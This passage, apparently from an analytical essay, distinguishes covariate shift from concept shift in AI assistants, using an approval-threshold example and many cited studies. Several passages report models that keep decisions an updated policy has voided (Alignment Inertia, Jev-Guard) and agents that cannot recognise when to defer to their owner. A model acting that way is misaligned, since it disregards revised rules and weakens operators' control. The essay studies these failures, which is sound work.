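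Treating the system's ability as part of the situation answers the objection. The target then specifies the correct behaviour for each combination of a question and the system's probability of answering it correctly, and it stays fixed as the system improves. Research on abstention already defines its labels this way. *R-Tuning* (2023) separated its training examples by what the model knew, and *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) calls a question "known" if the initial model answers it correctly. A correction that tells the March version of a model to say "I don't know" remains valid for that version, but applying it to the improved June version is a mistake.

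Terven and colleagues tested a system that works on this principle. One copy of the model Qwen3-14B proposes an answer, and a separately trained copy, the selector, estimates the probability that the answer is right. The system shows the answer only if the estimate exceeds the threshold. On TriviaQA, the system with the selector answered 30.9% of questions, with an error rate of 14.5% among those answers. A filter based on the original model's confidence answered 20.2%, with an error rate of 23.0%.

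On a second set of factual questions, the selector still beat the filter, but its average score was below zero, so the system would have scored higher by never answering. The rule about when to answer applied equally well to both sets, but the selector's estimates, which the researchers had adjusted only on TriviaQA, did not carry over to the second set.

The reply has a practical limit, because a system's ability can belong in the situation only if the system has some access to it. There is some evidence that models do. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) found that a correct answer had higher internal confidence than an incorrect one 73% to 86% of the time, even in a small model. But *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that could send emails, manage files and run commands, concluded that the agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them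 or when to defer to their owner. To the extent that a system cannot recognise its own limits, its ability is another hidden context. Even when a system has the relevant facts, it may not use them. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, warns that a model can score well with a policy that ignores what changed between scenarios.

One could avoid the problem by defining correct behaviour without reference to ability. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) does so for agents. In its definition, an agent should go ahead if the task and the available environment make success feasible and defer if they don't, so the target is the same for weak and strong agents. But norms about caution often need to take ability into account. Suppose a supplier sends a contract in Hungarian, which the assistant reads badly. The task is feasible, yet the company would surely want the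 assistant to pass the contract to a manager.

### The date as an input

If budgets, pathogens and abilities can all be part of the situation, so can the date. When the company raises its threshold on 1 March, one could say that its rule has always been "ask at $500 or more before 1 March, and at $800 or more from that date on". On this description, the target has not changed and the assistant has only encountered new dates. Any concept shift can be redescribed as covariate shift in this way, which threatens to make the distinction meaningless. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) comes close to this description by treating time as a variable and defining drift as any statistical dependence between the data and time.

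The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about learning from experience. Every emerald anyone has examined has been green. Goodman invented the word "grue", which *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) defines as "green before time t or blue after time t". If t is still in the future, every emerald examined so far has also been grue. The same observations therefore support both the prediction that emeralds will be green after t and the prediction that they will be blue.

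Mentioning a date doesn't rule out "grue", because which words need a date in their definitions depends on which words people start with. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) recounts Goodman's argument that "green" would seem contrived to people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (first blue, then green), since they could explain it only as "grue" until a certain date and "bleen" from then on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the lesson is that learning from experience requires us to separate the predicates we can project onto new cases from those we can't.

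Norms have the same problem. If "petty" describes purchases under $500 made before 1 March and purchases under $800 made on or after that date, the instruction "buy petty items without asking" stays the same all year. People who used this word would say that a company that kept its threshold at $500 had changed its rule in March.

A better test is whether the old corrections constrain the answers in the new context. If they don't, describing the change as covariate shift doesn't help. Adding the date fails this test. If the company can choose any of 1,024 thresholds from 1 March, the corrections from January and February rule out none of them, and the assistant can still make 10 mistakes, as it could when contracts had their own threshold.

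At the company whose threshold is a share of the department's budget, there are again 1,024 candidates, from 0.01% to 10.24% in steps of 0.01%. From a department with $50,000, the assistant has learned to ask at $500 and to buy at $499. These two corrections rule out every share except 1%. The threshold for a department with $80,000 must then be $800, so the assistant makes no mistakes there.

| Fact added to the situation | Old corrections | What they imply in the new context |
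|---|---|---|
| Department's budget | With $50,000 a month, ask at $500 and buy at $499 | With $80,000 a month, ask from $800 |
| Chance of being right | Say "I don't know" at 60%, answer at 80% | Answer at 90% |
| Known pathogens | Refuse to help strengthen interactions that known pathogens rely on | Refuse if the interaction is now one of these |
| Date | Before 1 March, ask at $500 and buy at $499 | Nothing about the threshold after 1 March |

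The date is sometimes useful. If the company lowers its threshold every December to save money, last December's corrections apply this December, so it helps to record the month. A full date, however, never recurs. *A Solution to Time-Varying Markov Decision Processes* (2016) similarly warns against simply adding time to the description of a robot's state, because a robot can return to a place but not to an earlier moment.

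The test doesn't solve Goodman's riddle, because its result depends on which rules count as candidates. If every rule that anyone could construct were a candidate, including strange ones such as "ask from 1% of the budget, except in departments with $80,000", old corrections would never constrain anything new. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* makes the same point about learning algorithms, whose success in new conditions depends on which hypotheses they favour by default. In practice, people already agree on many of these defaults. We can ask whether someone who knew the old norms and the new facts, but had not heard of any revision, could have worked out the new answer. That person could have worked out that the assistant should refuse to help with the protein, but could not have worked out from the date, 2 March, that the threshold was now $800. The assistant can learn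 the new threshold from the text of the new policy, but only because that text contains the company's new decision.

The same question helps in the less obvious case where the company raises its threshold because the assistant has become more reliable. If the original policy was "ask from $500 until you have made 1,000 purchases without a mistake, then from $800", the assistant's progress has only put it in a situation that the policy already covered. If the policy was "ask from $500", and a manager chose $800 after reviewing the assistant's record, nobody could have derived that figure from the old norms, since the manager could also have chosen $700 or $1,000. Growing capability can therefore lead to concept shift by giving people a reason to revise their norms.

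### When no answer is settled yet

In all these cases, either the old norms determined the new answer or somebody decided to change it. But sometimes the old norms don't determine an answer and nobody has decided on one. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI alignment, calls one way this happens *model splintering*. Most concepts depend on several features that normally occur together. When some of these features occur without the others, it becomes unclear what the concept applies to.

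*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses the example of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which was easy to check. When the heart stopped, the person also never responded again and the brain began to decay. Medicine then separated these features. A heart transplant patient's heart stops, but the patient may be walking around soon afterwards. A police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for repeatedly causing deaths. People now generally define death as brain death.

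Suppose an AI had learned from 10,000 cases before transplants existed, each with a verdict of "dead" or "alive". Defining death as "the heart has stopped" or as "the brain has permanently stopped working" would fit every verdict. The transplant patient is arguably an easy case, since nobody who saw her leave the hospital would call her dead. She was alive under the old concept, so an AI that called her dead would have learned the wrong rule. A patient whose brain has permanently stopped working while a ventilator keeps the heart beating is a harder case. The people who gave the 10,000 verdicts had never needed to choose between the two definitions, so their norms may not have settled it.

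The target is then not fixed, because it has no value for this patient until people decide on one. It has not changed either, because neither decision would contradict any of the 10,000 verdicts, so all the old corrections remain valid. In the earlier example of the $40-a-month contract, two rules also fitted every correction, but the company's policy already determined which was right, and the assistant only had to learn it. With the ventilator, more information about the old norms might not help. Once people decide, their decision is an addition in the sense of the previous section.

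Armstrong calls the response *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept to new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. If people cared about the heart mainly because a person whose heart had stopped would never come back, defining death as brain death preserves more of what mattered than a definition based on the heart. It helps to know the reasons behind the verdicts, because the verdicts alone don't show why people cared about the heart.

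An AI could do part of this work itself by noticing when features that used to appear together no longer do. Armstrong told Filan in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* that he and his colleagues built a test around this idea. An AI first sees pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" printed on them and of unsmiling people with the word "sad". It then sees pictures where the face and the word don't match. Instead of choosing one feature, it should produce several candidate rules, such as one based on the face and one on the word. The AI can tell from new, unlabeled pictures that it has to choose between rules, but not which rule is right.

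Armstrong thinks the concept of energy had only one real successor after relativity, whereas the everyday idea of temperature has at least two, the quantity physicists measure and the feeling of heat. He doesn't believe human values have a "true essence" that would always determine a single successor, so he thinks no theory guarantees that extrapolation will work or that it will fail, and that people will have to find out by experiment.

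He also connects the problem to capability. As a system becomes more capable, its model of the world changes, and goals defined in terms of the old model may stop making sense. If he is right, capable systems will reach some situations that no existing norm settles. These are neither new situations under an unchanged target nor revisions of the target, so they weaken the claim that growing capability mostly produces covariate shift.

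Extrapolation can also overturn settled answers. One of Armstrong's favourite examples is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which he regards as a successful extension of a moral idea. But where the law had barred women from voting, the change reversed an existing answer and voided every instruction to turn women away from the polls. For those instructions, the change was concept shift, no matter how faithful the new rule was to the original principle.

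## How can one tell which kind of shift has happened?

The most direct test is to have people judge old cases from the file of corrections again under the current norms, without seeing the old answers. If the new answers differ from the old ones, the target has changed. If they match, the next step is to run the system on the same cases. If the system used to get them right and now gets them wrong, its learned rule has changed. If it still gets them right and fails only on kinds of cases missing from the file, the situations have changed.

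| What happened | People judging the old cases again | Assistant on the old cases | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant gained a tool for signing contracts | Same answers as before | Gets them right, though it signs new contracts without asking | Covariate shift |
| The company raised its threshold to $800 | "Buy" for the $620 chair, where the file has "ask" | Still asks about the chair | Concept shift |
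| The provider updated the model | Same answers as before | Buys the chair without asking | Changed learned rule |

The assistant needs the same instructions and tools it had at the time, or the old cases become new situations. It should also face each case several times, because the same version can answer a question differently from one run to the next. Operators should repeat the test whenever they retrain the model, because a model retrained on a shifted mix can perform unpredictably on the old mix, according to *TRACE* (2026).

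Two changes can also cancel out. Suppose the company raises its threshold to $800 in the same month that a faulty update makes the assistant ask only about purchases of $800 or more. The assistant is then right not to ask about the $620 chair, and nobody notices that the update changed its behaviour. To catch this, the company needs a record of both what the assistant did and what it should have done.

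If the company has kept its old policy, people can also apply it to the new cases, such as the supplier contracts, which the $500 rule already covered. If careful judges can't agree on what the old norms imply, the new case may be one that nobody has settled yet.

### Judges who change their minds

People don't always give the same answer twice, even under the same norms. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of antithesis in research papers and were shown 80 of them again without warning. One annotator kept the original label on 61 of the 80 and the other on 67, so 24% and 16% of the labels changed for no outside reason. One of the labels was whether a phrase is annoying, which is more a matter of taste than whether a $620 purchase needs approval. A company should therefore see less noise in its approval decisions, though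 still some.

The higher threshold changes the correct answer for 20% of requests, about as many as these annotators changed without any revision, but the pattern of changes is different. The first annotator moved three items into the "annoying" category and four out of it, as one would expect from chance. After the company's revision, every changed answer concerns a purchase from $500 to $799 and goes from "ask" to "buy". If 20 of 100 old cases change and all go the same way, chance is a poor explanation, since 20 coin tosses all come up heads about once in a million tries. The company can also measure the noise by asking its judges to apply the old policy to some of the cases.

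A change of staff can look like a change of norms. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) calls this "annotation drift" and traces it to new team members and altered procedures. Suppose a stricter manager takes over purchasing and wants to be asked about a $480 desk that the previous manager allowed without question. If the written policy determines what is correct, the new manager has made a mistake and the target is the same. If the company leaves such decisions to whoever runs purchasing, the target has changed, even though nobody announced it.

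Training can reduce disagreement between judges. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), experts compared pairs of policy directives and labeled how one related to the other. Independent coders kept disagreeing about which pairs counted as related. The researchers then wrote a guide, prepared 90 training pairs with the right labels and the reasons for them, and held out 30 more pairs to measure agreement before and after the training. The held-out pairs matter because judges who have just discussed a case will naturally agree about it.

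A company that knows what it revised has to recheck only the cases that a reversal might affect. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends announcing each change in writing with the date it takes effect, which lets a reviewer see which rules a past judge was applying. For *The Causal News Corpus* (2022), a set of news sentences labelled for cause and effect, a curator picked out the earlier examples that each major guideline change might affect and discussed them with all the annotators. They changed 33 labels as a result.

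If the company only suspects a change, it can check a random sample of its past corrections. If 2% of them are void, a sample of 150 would miss all the void ones only about 5% of the time. A revision that voids one correction in a thousand is much harder to find, because the same sample would miss it 86% of the time.

### Splitting a rise in errors into three parts

Judging old cases again reveals whether the answers changed, but not how much of the system's trouble comes from that. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, offers a way to measure it. To isolate the effect of changed answers, one has to compare error rates before and after on the same situations. If p is the old mix of situations and q the new one, the researchers make the comparison on a shared mix s, with

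s(x) proportional to p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The shared mix gives the most weight to situations that are common in both periods, and none to a situation that is missing from either. With r_old and r_new for the system's error rates in each situation, the change in its overall error is

Σ (s − p)·r_old + Σ s·(r_new − r_old) + Σ (q − s)·r_new

The sums run over all situations. The *more-common-cases* term, Σ (s − p)·r_old, is positive if familiar but difficult cases have become more frequent. The *changed-answers* term, Σ s·(r_new − r_old), compares the two periods on the same mix of situations. The *new-cases* term, Σ (q − s)·r_new, covers situations that were rare or absent before.

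Suppose 90% of the assistant's purchases used to cost less than $500 and the rest cost $500 to $799. Now the company also makes larger purchases.

| Purchase | Old mix p | New mix q | pq/(p + q) | Shared mix s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $500 | 90% | 50% | 0.321 | 82.8% |
| $500 to $799 | 10% | 20% | 0.067 | 17.2% |
| $800 or more | 0% | 30% | 0 | 0% |

The assistant used to err on 2% of purchases below $500 and 5% of those from $500 to $799, or 2.3% overall. In one version, the approval rule stays the same, and the assistant does as well as before on familiar purchases but errs on 40% of those at $800 or more, perhaps because many of them are contracts. In the other version, the company raises its threshold to $800, but the assistant still asks about 95% of purchases from $500 to $799, which used to be correct and is now a mistake.

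| | Rule unchanged | Threshold raised to $800 |
|---|---|---|
| New error rate, less than $500 | 2% | 2% |
| New error rate, $500 to $799 | 5% | 95% |
| New error rate, $800 or more | 40% | 2% |
| New error rate overall | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| Rise due to commoner cases | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Rise due to changed answers | 0 points | 15.5 points |
| Rise due to new cases | 11.5 points | 2.6 points |

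The 2.6 points in the last column are misleading, because the assistant handles the new, larger purchases well. Nearly all of those points come from purchases between $500 and $799, which make up 20% of the new mix but only 17.2% of the shared one. Cai and colleagues warn that the split between the term for cases that became more common and the term for new cases is partly arbitrary. The choice of shared mix is also a convention. If s is instead proportional to the smaller of p and q, the three terms for the raised threshold become 0.2, 15.0 and 3.1 points, and the diagnosis stays the same.

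Real situations seldom fall neatly into three bands, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict whether a case comes from the old data or the new, and weight each case by how easily it could have come from the other set. The method needs labelled cases from both periods, but far fewer new ones than training a new model would.

Their main example is the model from the previous section that predicts whether people have a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% in Maryland. They attributed 6.3 points of the loss to changed answers, 1.4 to new cases and 0.8 to more common cases, with standard errors of about one point or less. After they added people's education to the data and retrained the model in West Virginia, it reached 70% in Maryland. In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and used it on the general population.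 They attributed nearly all of the loss, 17.2 points, to new cases, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

The changed-answers term can also mislead. It assumes that the system is the same in both periods. If the company had kept its $500 rule and a faulty update had made the assistant ask only about purchases of $800 or more, the error rates would again be 2%, 95% and 2%, and the three terms would be the same as for the raised threshold. Having people judge the $620 chair again would distinguish the two cases, because they would still say "ask" if the update were at fault. The term can be zero even when the target has changed. For example, an assistant that asks about half of the purchases from $500 to $799 is wrong half the time under either threshold.

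The way a system represents its inputs can move errors from one term to another. Cai and colleagues compared two classifiers of land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. They described each image by the classifier's own internal features. An ordinary classifier lost 7.4 points of accuracy, none of it from changed answers. The other classifier used DANN, a method that trains a model to represent old and new images so similarly that they can't be told apart. It lost 7.0 points, 5.3 of them from changed answers. By making old and new images look alike, DANN had hidden differences that affected the correct label.

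### When old and new situations don't meet

The shared mix in the purchasing example deliberately gives no weight to purchases of $800 or more, because the old records contain none. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, by Hongbo Chen and Li Charlie Xia, proves that the usual measure of concept shift, the average difference between the old and new correct answers, can take any value if it includes situations missing from the old data. The old purchases fit the rule "ask from $500" and the stranger rule "ask from $500 to $799" equally well. If today's rule is "ask from $500", then 0% of the answers in the new mix have changed if the old rule was the first one, and 30% if it was the second. More records of small purchases wouldn't show which it was, so someone would have to look up the old policy or ask the people who applied it.

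Chen and Xia repair the definition with *optimal transport*, a way of measuring how far apart two distributions are. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a distance between situations.
2. Match the old mix with the new one so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. A setting called β spreads each match over several partners, which guarantees a single solution.
3. Compare the old correct answer with the new one in each matched pair, and take the average.

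If every situation has one correct answer and differing answers simply count as 1, the result is

concept shift = Σ γ(x, x′) · [f_old(x) ≠ f_new(x′)]

where γ(x, x′) is the share of the mix that the matching assigns to the pair of old situation x and new situation x′. This number exists even when the old and new situations have nothing in common. It assumes, however, that the chosen distance puts together situations that ought to have the same answer. A distance based on price would match a $600 contract with a $600 web order, while one based on the supplier might match it with a $40 order from the same firm. Under the company's rule the price is what matters, but the data alone don't say so.

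The repaired measure can also be large when no norm has changed. In the version of the example where the rule stays at $500, 10% of the old purchases needed approval and 50% of the new ones do. Any matching must therefore pair "buy" with "ask" at least 40% of the time, so the measured concept shift is at least 40%. If the company raises its threshold to $800 and the matching goes by price, the measured shift is between 20% and 40%, depending on how the matching breaks ties. An ordinary change in the mix of purchases can thus score as high as a real revision of the rule, or higher. The paper's main result, a limit on how much a model's error can rise, is unaffected, because unfamiliar cases with different answers are a danger to the model. But a company can't use the measure to find out which of its corrections are void. The same caution applies to a test on enzymes, where Chen and Xia attribute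 the failure of stability predictions on unfamiliar enzyme families to a large concept shift.

*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) takes the opposite approach and counts only differences inside the overlap. The method pools equal numbers of old and new labelled cases and trains two classifiers to guess which set each case came from. One sees only the situation, and the other also sees the correct answer. If the second guesses better, the target has changed. After the threshold rises, a $620 purchase labelled "ask" must be an old case and one labelled "buy" must be new, whereas the label on a $90 purchase is the same in both sets and doesn't help. When both sets have the same mix of situations and each situation has one correct answer, the second classifier's improvement over the first, as a share of its maximum, equals R, the share of situations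 whose correct answer has changed. For the higher threshold, R is 20%.

Oda proves that this measure is zero under pure covariate shift, however large the shift. In a simulated test with no change in the rule, the estimates stayed within 0.002 of zero as the old and new inputs moved apart. A rival method trains one model on each set and tests it on the other. Its score rose to 0.346 because the models failed on unfamiliar inputs, and those failures looked like a change in the rule.

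A zero can mean either that the rule is unchanged or that the measure can't detect a change. The second happens when the situation alone reveals which set a case came from, because the correct answer then adds no information. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) therefore adds a third verdict, "incomparable", to "real" and "virtual" drift. The monitor gives this verdict when the situations alone provide more than 90% of the information needed to tell the sets apart. The recommended response is to collect more data or start a new baseline, without concluding that the rule is intact.

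### Finding the cases that got worse

An average error rate can hide a revision that affects only a few cases. If furniture makes up 2% of the assistant's requests and the company raises the threshold for furniture alone, the assistant might get half of its furniture requests wrong while its overall error rate rises by only one percentage point. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework called SHIFT for finding such groups. Users first set a minimum group size and the largest drop in performance they will tolerate. SHIFT then tests whether covariate shift has caused a larger drop in any group of at least that size, and runs a separate test for drops caused by a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes. It uses one part of the data to find the group that seems worst affected and the rest to check it, so that the search itself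 doesn't produce false alarms.

If SHIFT finds such a group, it tests whether a change in a few variables would explain the loss. In one case, a model trained on Nebraska census data to predict who had public health insurance lost 13.7 points of accuracy in Louisiana. The test for a changed relationship picked out a group, about half of the Louisiana data, in which accuracy fell by 19.4 points. Changes in demographic variables could explain both kinds of loss. Singh and colleagues updated the model for only that group and those variables, and it did slightly better overall than one retrained for everyone, although the margins of error overlapped.

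Their hospital case turned out to be a difference in data extraction rather than either kind of shift. A model that predicted which patients would soon return to hospital lost 6.1 points when it moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly treats poorer patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency department visits as an explanation for both covariate shift and a changed relationship. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted that figure differently. Once they corrected this, covariate shift no longer caused a significant loss in any group. The purchasing company could run into the same problem if one supplier quoted prices with tax and another without.

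Methods that diagnose concept shift by elimination can mistake data problems for it. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) describes one such method for credit scoring. It checks whether a drop in the model's performance is explained by a change in the mix of borrowers, then by covariate shift, and attributes whatever remains to a breakdown of the relationship the model originally learned. A recording error or a missing variable could end up in that remainder, and the lender might then rebuild the model when only the data needed fixing.

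In simulations with 8,000 cases from each setting, SHIFT detected a changed relationship in a small group only 56% of the time, though the two rival tests did so only 26% and 6% of the time. Its second stage flags any variable that the data can't rule out, so it may flag many when the dataset is small, and Singh and colleagues expect a person to check them. SHIFT works best on tables of data. Its first stage can also handle free text once a model has turned each text into a list of numbers, but for the second stage someone has to define in advance the concepts to look for.

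### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal concept shift

All of these methods need correct answers from after the change because, as Kouw and Loog explain, estimating P(Y|X) requires seeing X and Y together. Suppose the company raises its threshold on 1 March and its staff go on ordering the same things. The requests for March will look just like those for February, so no algorithm that reads only the requests can detect the revision.

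Some researchers, including Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), nevertheless claim to detect concept drift without labels. This would be useful in finance, where labels can arrive long after a model has made its predictions. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that detectors that watch only the inputs assume the inputs and the correct answers usually change together. This is often true, and a monitor would detect an increase in orders for $700 items after the threshold rose. But it would detect the same increase if the office had merely run out of chairs, and the two events call for different treatment of the file.

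Watching the system's errors has the reverse problem. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) found in experiments that no single measure identifies the type of drift, because accuracy mixes the effects of changed inputs, changed answers and the model's own adaptation. Oda compared common detectors on artificial data streams. Error-based detectors raised alarms even when only the inputs had changed, and users normally take such alarms as a reason to retrain. An input-based detector missed every change in the rule. Oda's own monitor, which uses both inputs and labels, made no mistakes in 40 runs, although that is too few to rule out a failure rate of up to about 9%.

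On a real insect dataset with temperature changes at known times, the monitor classified every change as a mixture of covariate shift and concept shift. It also showed that some later periods followed nearly the same rule as earlier ones. With a similar result for its archived corrections, a company would know which ones apply again.

The labels also have to arrive in time. Without a delay, Oda's monitor took 1,300 cases to detect a changed rule. It took 2,300 when labels were delayed by 1,000 cases and 3,300 when they were delayed by 2,000. It detected covariate shift as quickly as before, since that needs no labels. For the purchasing assistant, the delay would depend on which way the threshold moved. After a rise to $800, managers would see the needless requests the same day. After a cut to $300, unapproved $400 purchases might not surface until the next audit. At 1,000 requests a month,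 with quarterly audits, about 3,000 requests could pass before the first label arrives.

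## What goes wrong when the two are confused?

Suppose the company has 1,000 corrections on file, and in 300 of them it told the assistant to ask before making purchases of $500 to $799. If the assistant gains a contract tool and starts signing contracts without asking, all 1,000 corrections still apply. If the company instead raises its threshold to $800, those 300 no longer apply. The company will discard valid corrections if it mistakes the contract problem for a rule change, and it will keep the 300 outdated ones if it mistakes the rule change for a problem with unfamiliar requests.

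### Throwing away valid corrections

Ordinary drift-handling software can discard valid corrections without anyone deciding to. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes detectors that treat a significant rise in the error rate as drift and then retrain the learner on recent cases, usually drawn from a buffer that drops old data when full. When the assistant starts signing contracts unasked, its error rate rises and the detector triggers retraining.

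Suppose the buffer holds 100 corrections, all telling the assistant to ask about contracts of $2,000 or more. These corrections are consistent with all 1,024 candidate thresholds, so the halving algorithm could again make up to 10 mistakes. The assistant might ask about everything, including the $90 toner, or it might order the $620 chair without asking again.

Corrections can also fade, because some systems multiply the weight of every old case by a fixed factor whenever a new one arrives. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) does this with the preference data used to train language models. With a factor of 0.99, a correction keeps half its weight after about 69 newer ones and about a thousandth after 690. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes that such methods discount "by recency and not by identity". A long run of corrections about contracts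 would therefore leave those about chairs with almost no weight, even though the rule for chairs is the same.

Forgetting old cases helps only where the correct answer has changed. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) builds on this by giving a decision tree the time of each case as an extra input. The tree can then learn to ignore old cases in some regions and use them in the rest. After the threshold rises, it would need to forget only the old purchases from $500 to $799.

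The confusion can also lead a company to change the rule itself. If the assistant has signed contracts unasked for months, a manager may conclude that the $500 rule doesn't suit contracts and propose letting the assistant sign them up to $5,000. The old rule was fine for contracts, but the assistant failed to apply it. If the company accepts the proposal for that reason, it changes a good rule to match the assistant's mistake.

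Inconsistent judges can reopen settled questions too. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people over several sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to simplify how they decided, and others to vary at random. Models trained on the answers of the least consistent people became less accurate over time, just as they would if people's values had really changed. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but they found it hard to tell the two apart from choices alone.

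### Keeping void corrections

Now suppose the company raises its threshold but assumes the assistant makes needless requests because the purchases are unfamiliar, so it keeps all 1,000 corrections and adds new ones. A learner that follows the majority of its corrections will keep asking about purchases of $500 to $799 until it has more than 300 new corrections in favor of buying. At 200 such purchases a month, managers would answer needless requests for about six weeks.

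The damage is worse if the company also uses the file as a test.

| Assistant | Score on the old file | Score with the 300 void corrections deleted | Score with the 300 relabelled "buy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still asks from $500 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Asks from $800, as the company now wants | 70% | 100% | 100% |

An assistant that obeys the new rule scores 30 points lower on the old file, so a company that rejects any version scoring lower than the last would reject the one that works. Only relabelling the void corrections fixes both problems, because deleting them removes the false alarm but leaves a test that doesn't distinguish the two assistants.

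Tests of factual knowledge already have this problem. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that between 24% and 64% of time-sensitive questions in the benchmarks it examined had outdated answers. Newer models were more likely to be marked wrong for giving the current answer.

Changing the written policy may not override what a system has learned. In one case from *Jev-Guard* (2026), which tests how models apply editable policies to agents' actions, a policy let an agent keep certain data for up to 90 days. The researchers then cut the limit to 30 days. The model still classified a 90-day request as compliant, though its separate safety prediction correctly changed to "unsafe".

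Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, measured such resistance in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They first had the models decide, without any policy, whether to remove or allow 500 medical claims and 500 social media posts. They then added a more permissive or a stricter policy to the instructions. Under the permissive policies, the models kept 20% to 49% of their decisions to remove content. Under the stricter ones, they kept 33% to 90% of their decisions to allow it.

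These figures overstate the resistance, because the measure counts everything a model had allowed as a conflict with the stricter policy, including content that policy still permits, such as medical claims with mainstream support. The same problem affects a result that Barreto and colleagues call paradoxical. When they trained Llama further on labels from the stricter hate-speech policy, it reversed its decision on 75% of the hate speech and 79% of the offensive posts it had allowed, but on only 5% of the posts that were neither. The policy never called for removing those, so leaving them up was correct. The first two figures are better evidence, and they suggest that about a quarter of the decisions the stricter policy had voided survived the training.

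Adding rules seems easier. *BabelSafe* (2026) tested a model that reads the safety rules each time it judges a text. The model scored almost the same on newly introduced rules as on older ones. But a new rule doesn't usually require a model to reverse an answer it has already learned.

### What outdated labels cost in an experiment

*ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of both errors on a Tencent system that checks advertisements. The company had introduced new rules, such as a ban on ads that exploit parents' anxiety about school results. Some ads in its records broke the new rules but were still labelled "compliant". The table gives the share of violations that the model Qwen3-VL-8B caught after different kinds of training.

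| Training data | Violations of old rules caught | Violations of new rules caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 54.1% |
| Old labels only | 85.8% | 44.3% |
| New labels only | 43.2% | 74.8% |
| New labels and 40% of the old ones | 78.5% | 73.3% |
| New labels, with a penalty for changing what mattered for the old rules | 79.4% | 74.1% |
| ARGUS, which judges old ads again under the new rules | 84.1% | 83.6% |

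Training on the old labels alone left the model worse at spotting new violations than no training. The same happened on a public set of Chinese memes, where the model caught 26% of a newly banned kind before training on the old labels and 15% after. Ji and colleagues describe the 43.2% as catastrophic forgetting, but it is close to the untrained model's 48.2%, so the model may never have learned the old rules.

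Discarding all the old labels lowered the score on the old rules by 35 points compared with keeping 40% of them, while keeping them lowered the score on the new rules by only 1.5 points. The balance would be different if a revision had invalidated most of the old labels. ARGUS caught the most violations of the new rules, and nearly as many violations of the old ones as the model trained on old labels alone, but some of its advantage may come from its training method. One model generates the case that an ad breaks the rules, another generates the ad's defense, and a third gives a verdict, which is used to train the system by reinforcement learning.

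An audit can also mistake valid old labels for outdated ones. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a language model to check 92,840 pairs of answers from two well-known safety datasets, in which people had marked the better answer of each pair. In one dataset, the preferred answer was unsafe 82.2% of the time. In the other, the rejected answer was safe 87.2% of the time. Only 10,931 pairs had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. But annotators of the first dataset had only marked which answer was safer, so their labels can be correct even when both answers are unsafe. These figures therefore don't show that most of the labels were out of date.

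### Why reweighting makes void corrections worse

The standard remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting. Each old case gets the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) is its share of the old records and q(x) its share of current situations. If large purchases are 1% of the file and 10% of current requests, each correction about them counts ten times. As *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) explains, the method assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same. It can't help with supplier contracts if the file contains none, because there is nothing to weight.

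When the target has changed, the share of the weighted file that is void is

Σ p(x) · w(x) · [f_old(x) ≠ f_new(x)] = Σ q(x) · [f_old(x) ≠ f_new(x)]

The right-hand side is the share of current requests whose correct answer has changed. Suppose staff respond to the higher threshold by ordering more expensive items, and purchases of $500 to $799 grow to 40% of requests. These purchases make up 30% of the file, so each of the 300 void corrections gets a weight of 0.4/0.3, and together they count as 400. The assistant now needs more than 400 new corrections to outweigh them, instead of more than 300. The weighting increases the old rule's influence over the purchases that the revision encouraged. It would reduce the harm only if these purchases became rarer than they are in the file.

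More old data doesn't help either. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) cites a result showing that ridge regression, a standard statistical method, can fail under strong concept shift even with infinite data.

### Tying a new model to earlier ones

Developers who update a model also want it to keep the good behaviour it already has. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of how language models can keep learning, summarise the training objective as

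loss = current preference loss + λ · R(new model, earlier models) − γ · M

Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. The *retention term* R penalises the new model for departing from earlier ones, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The optional term M uses a memory of older preferences.

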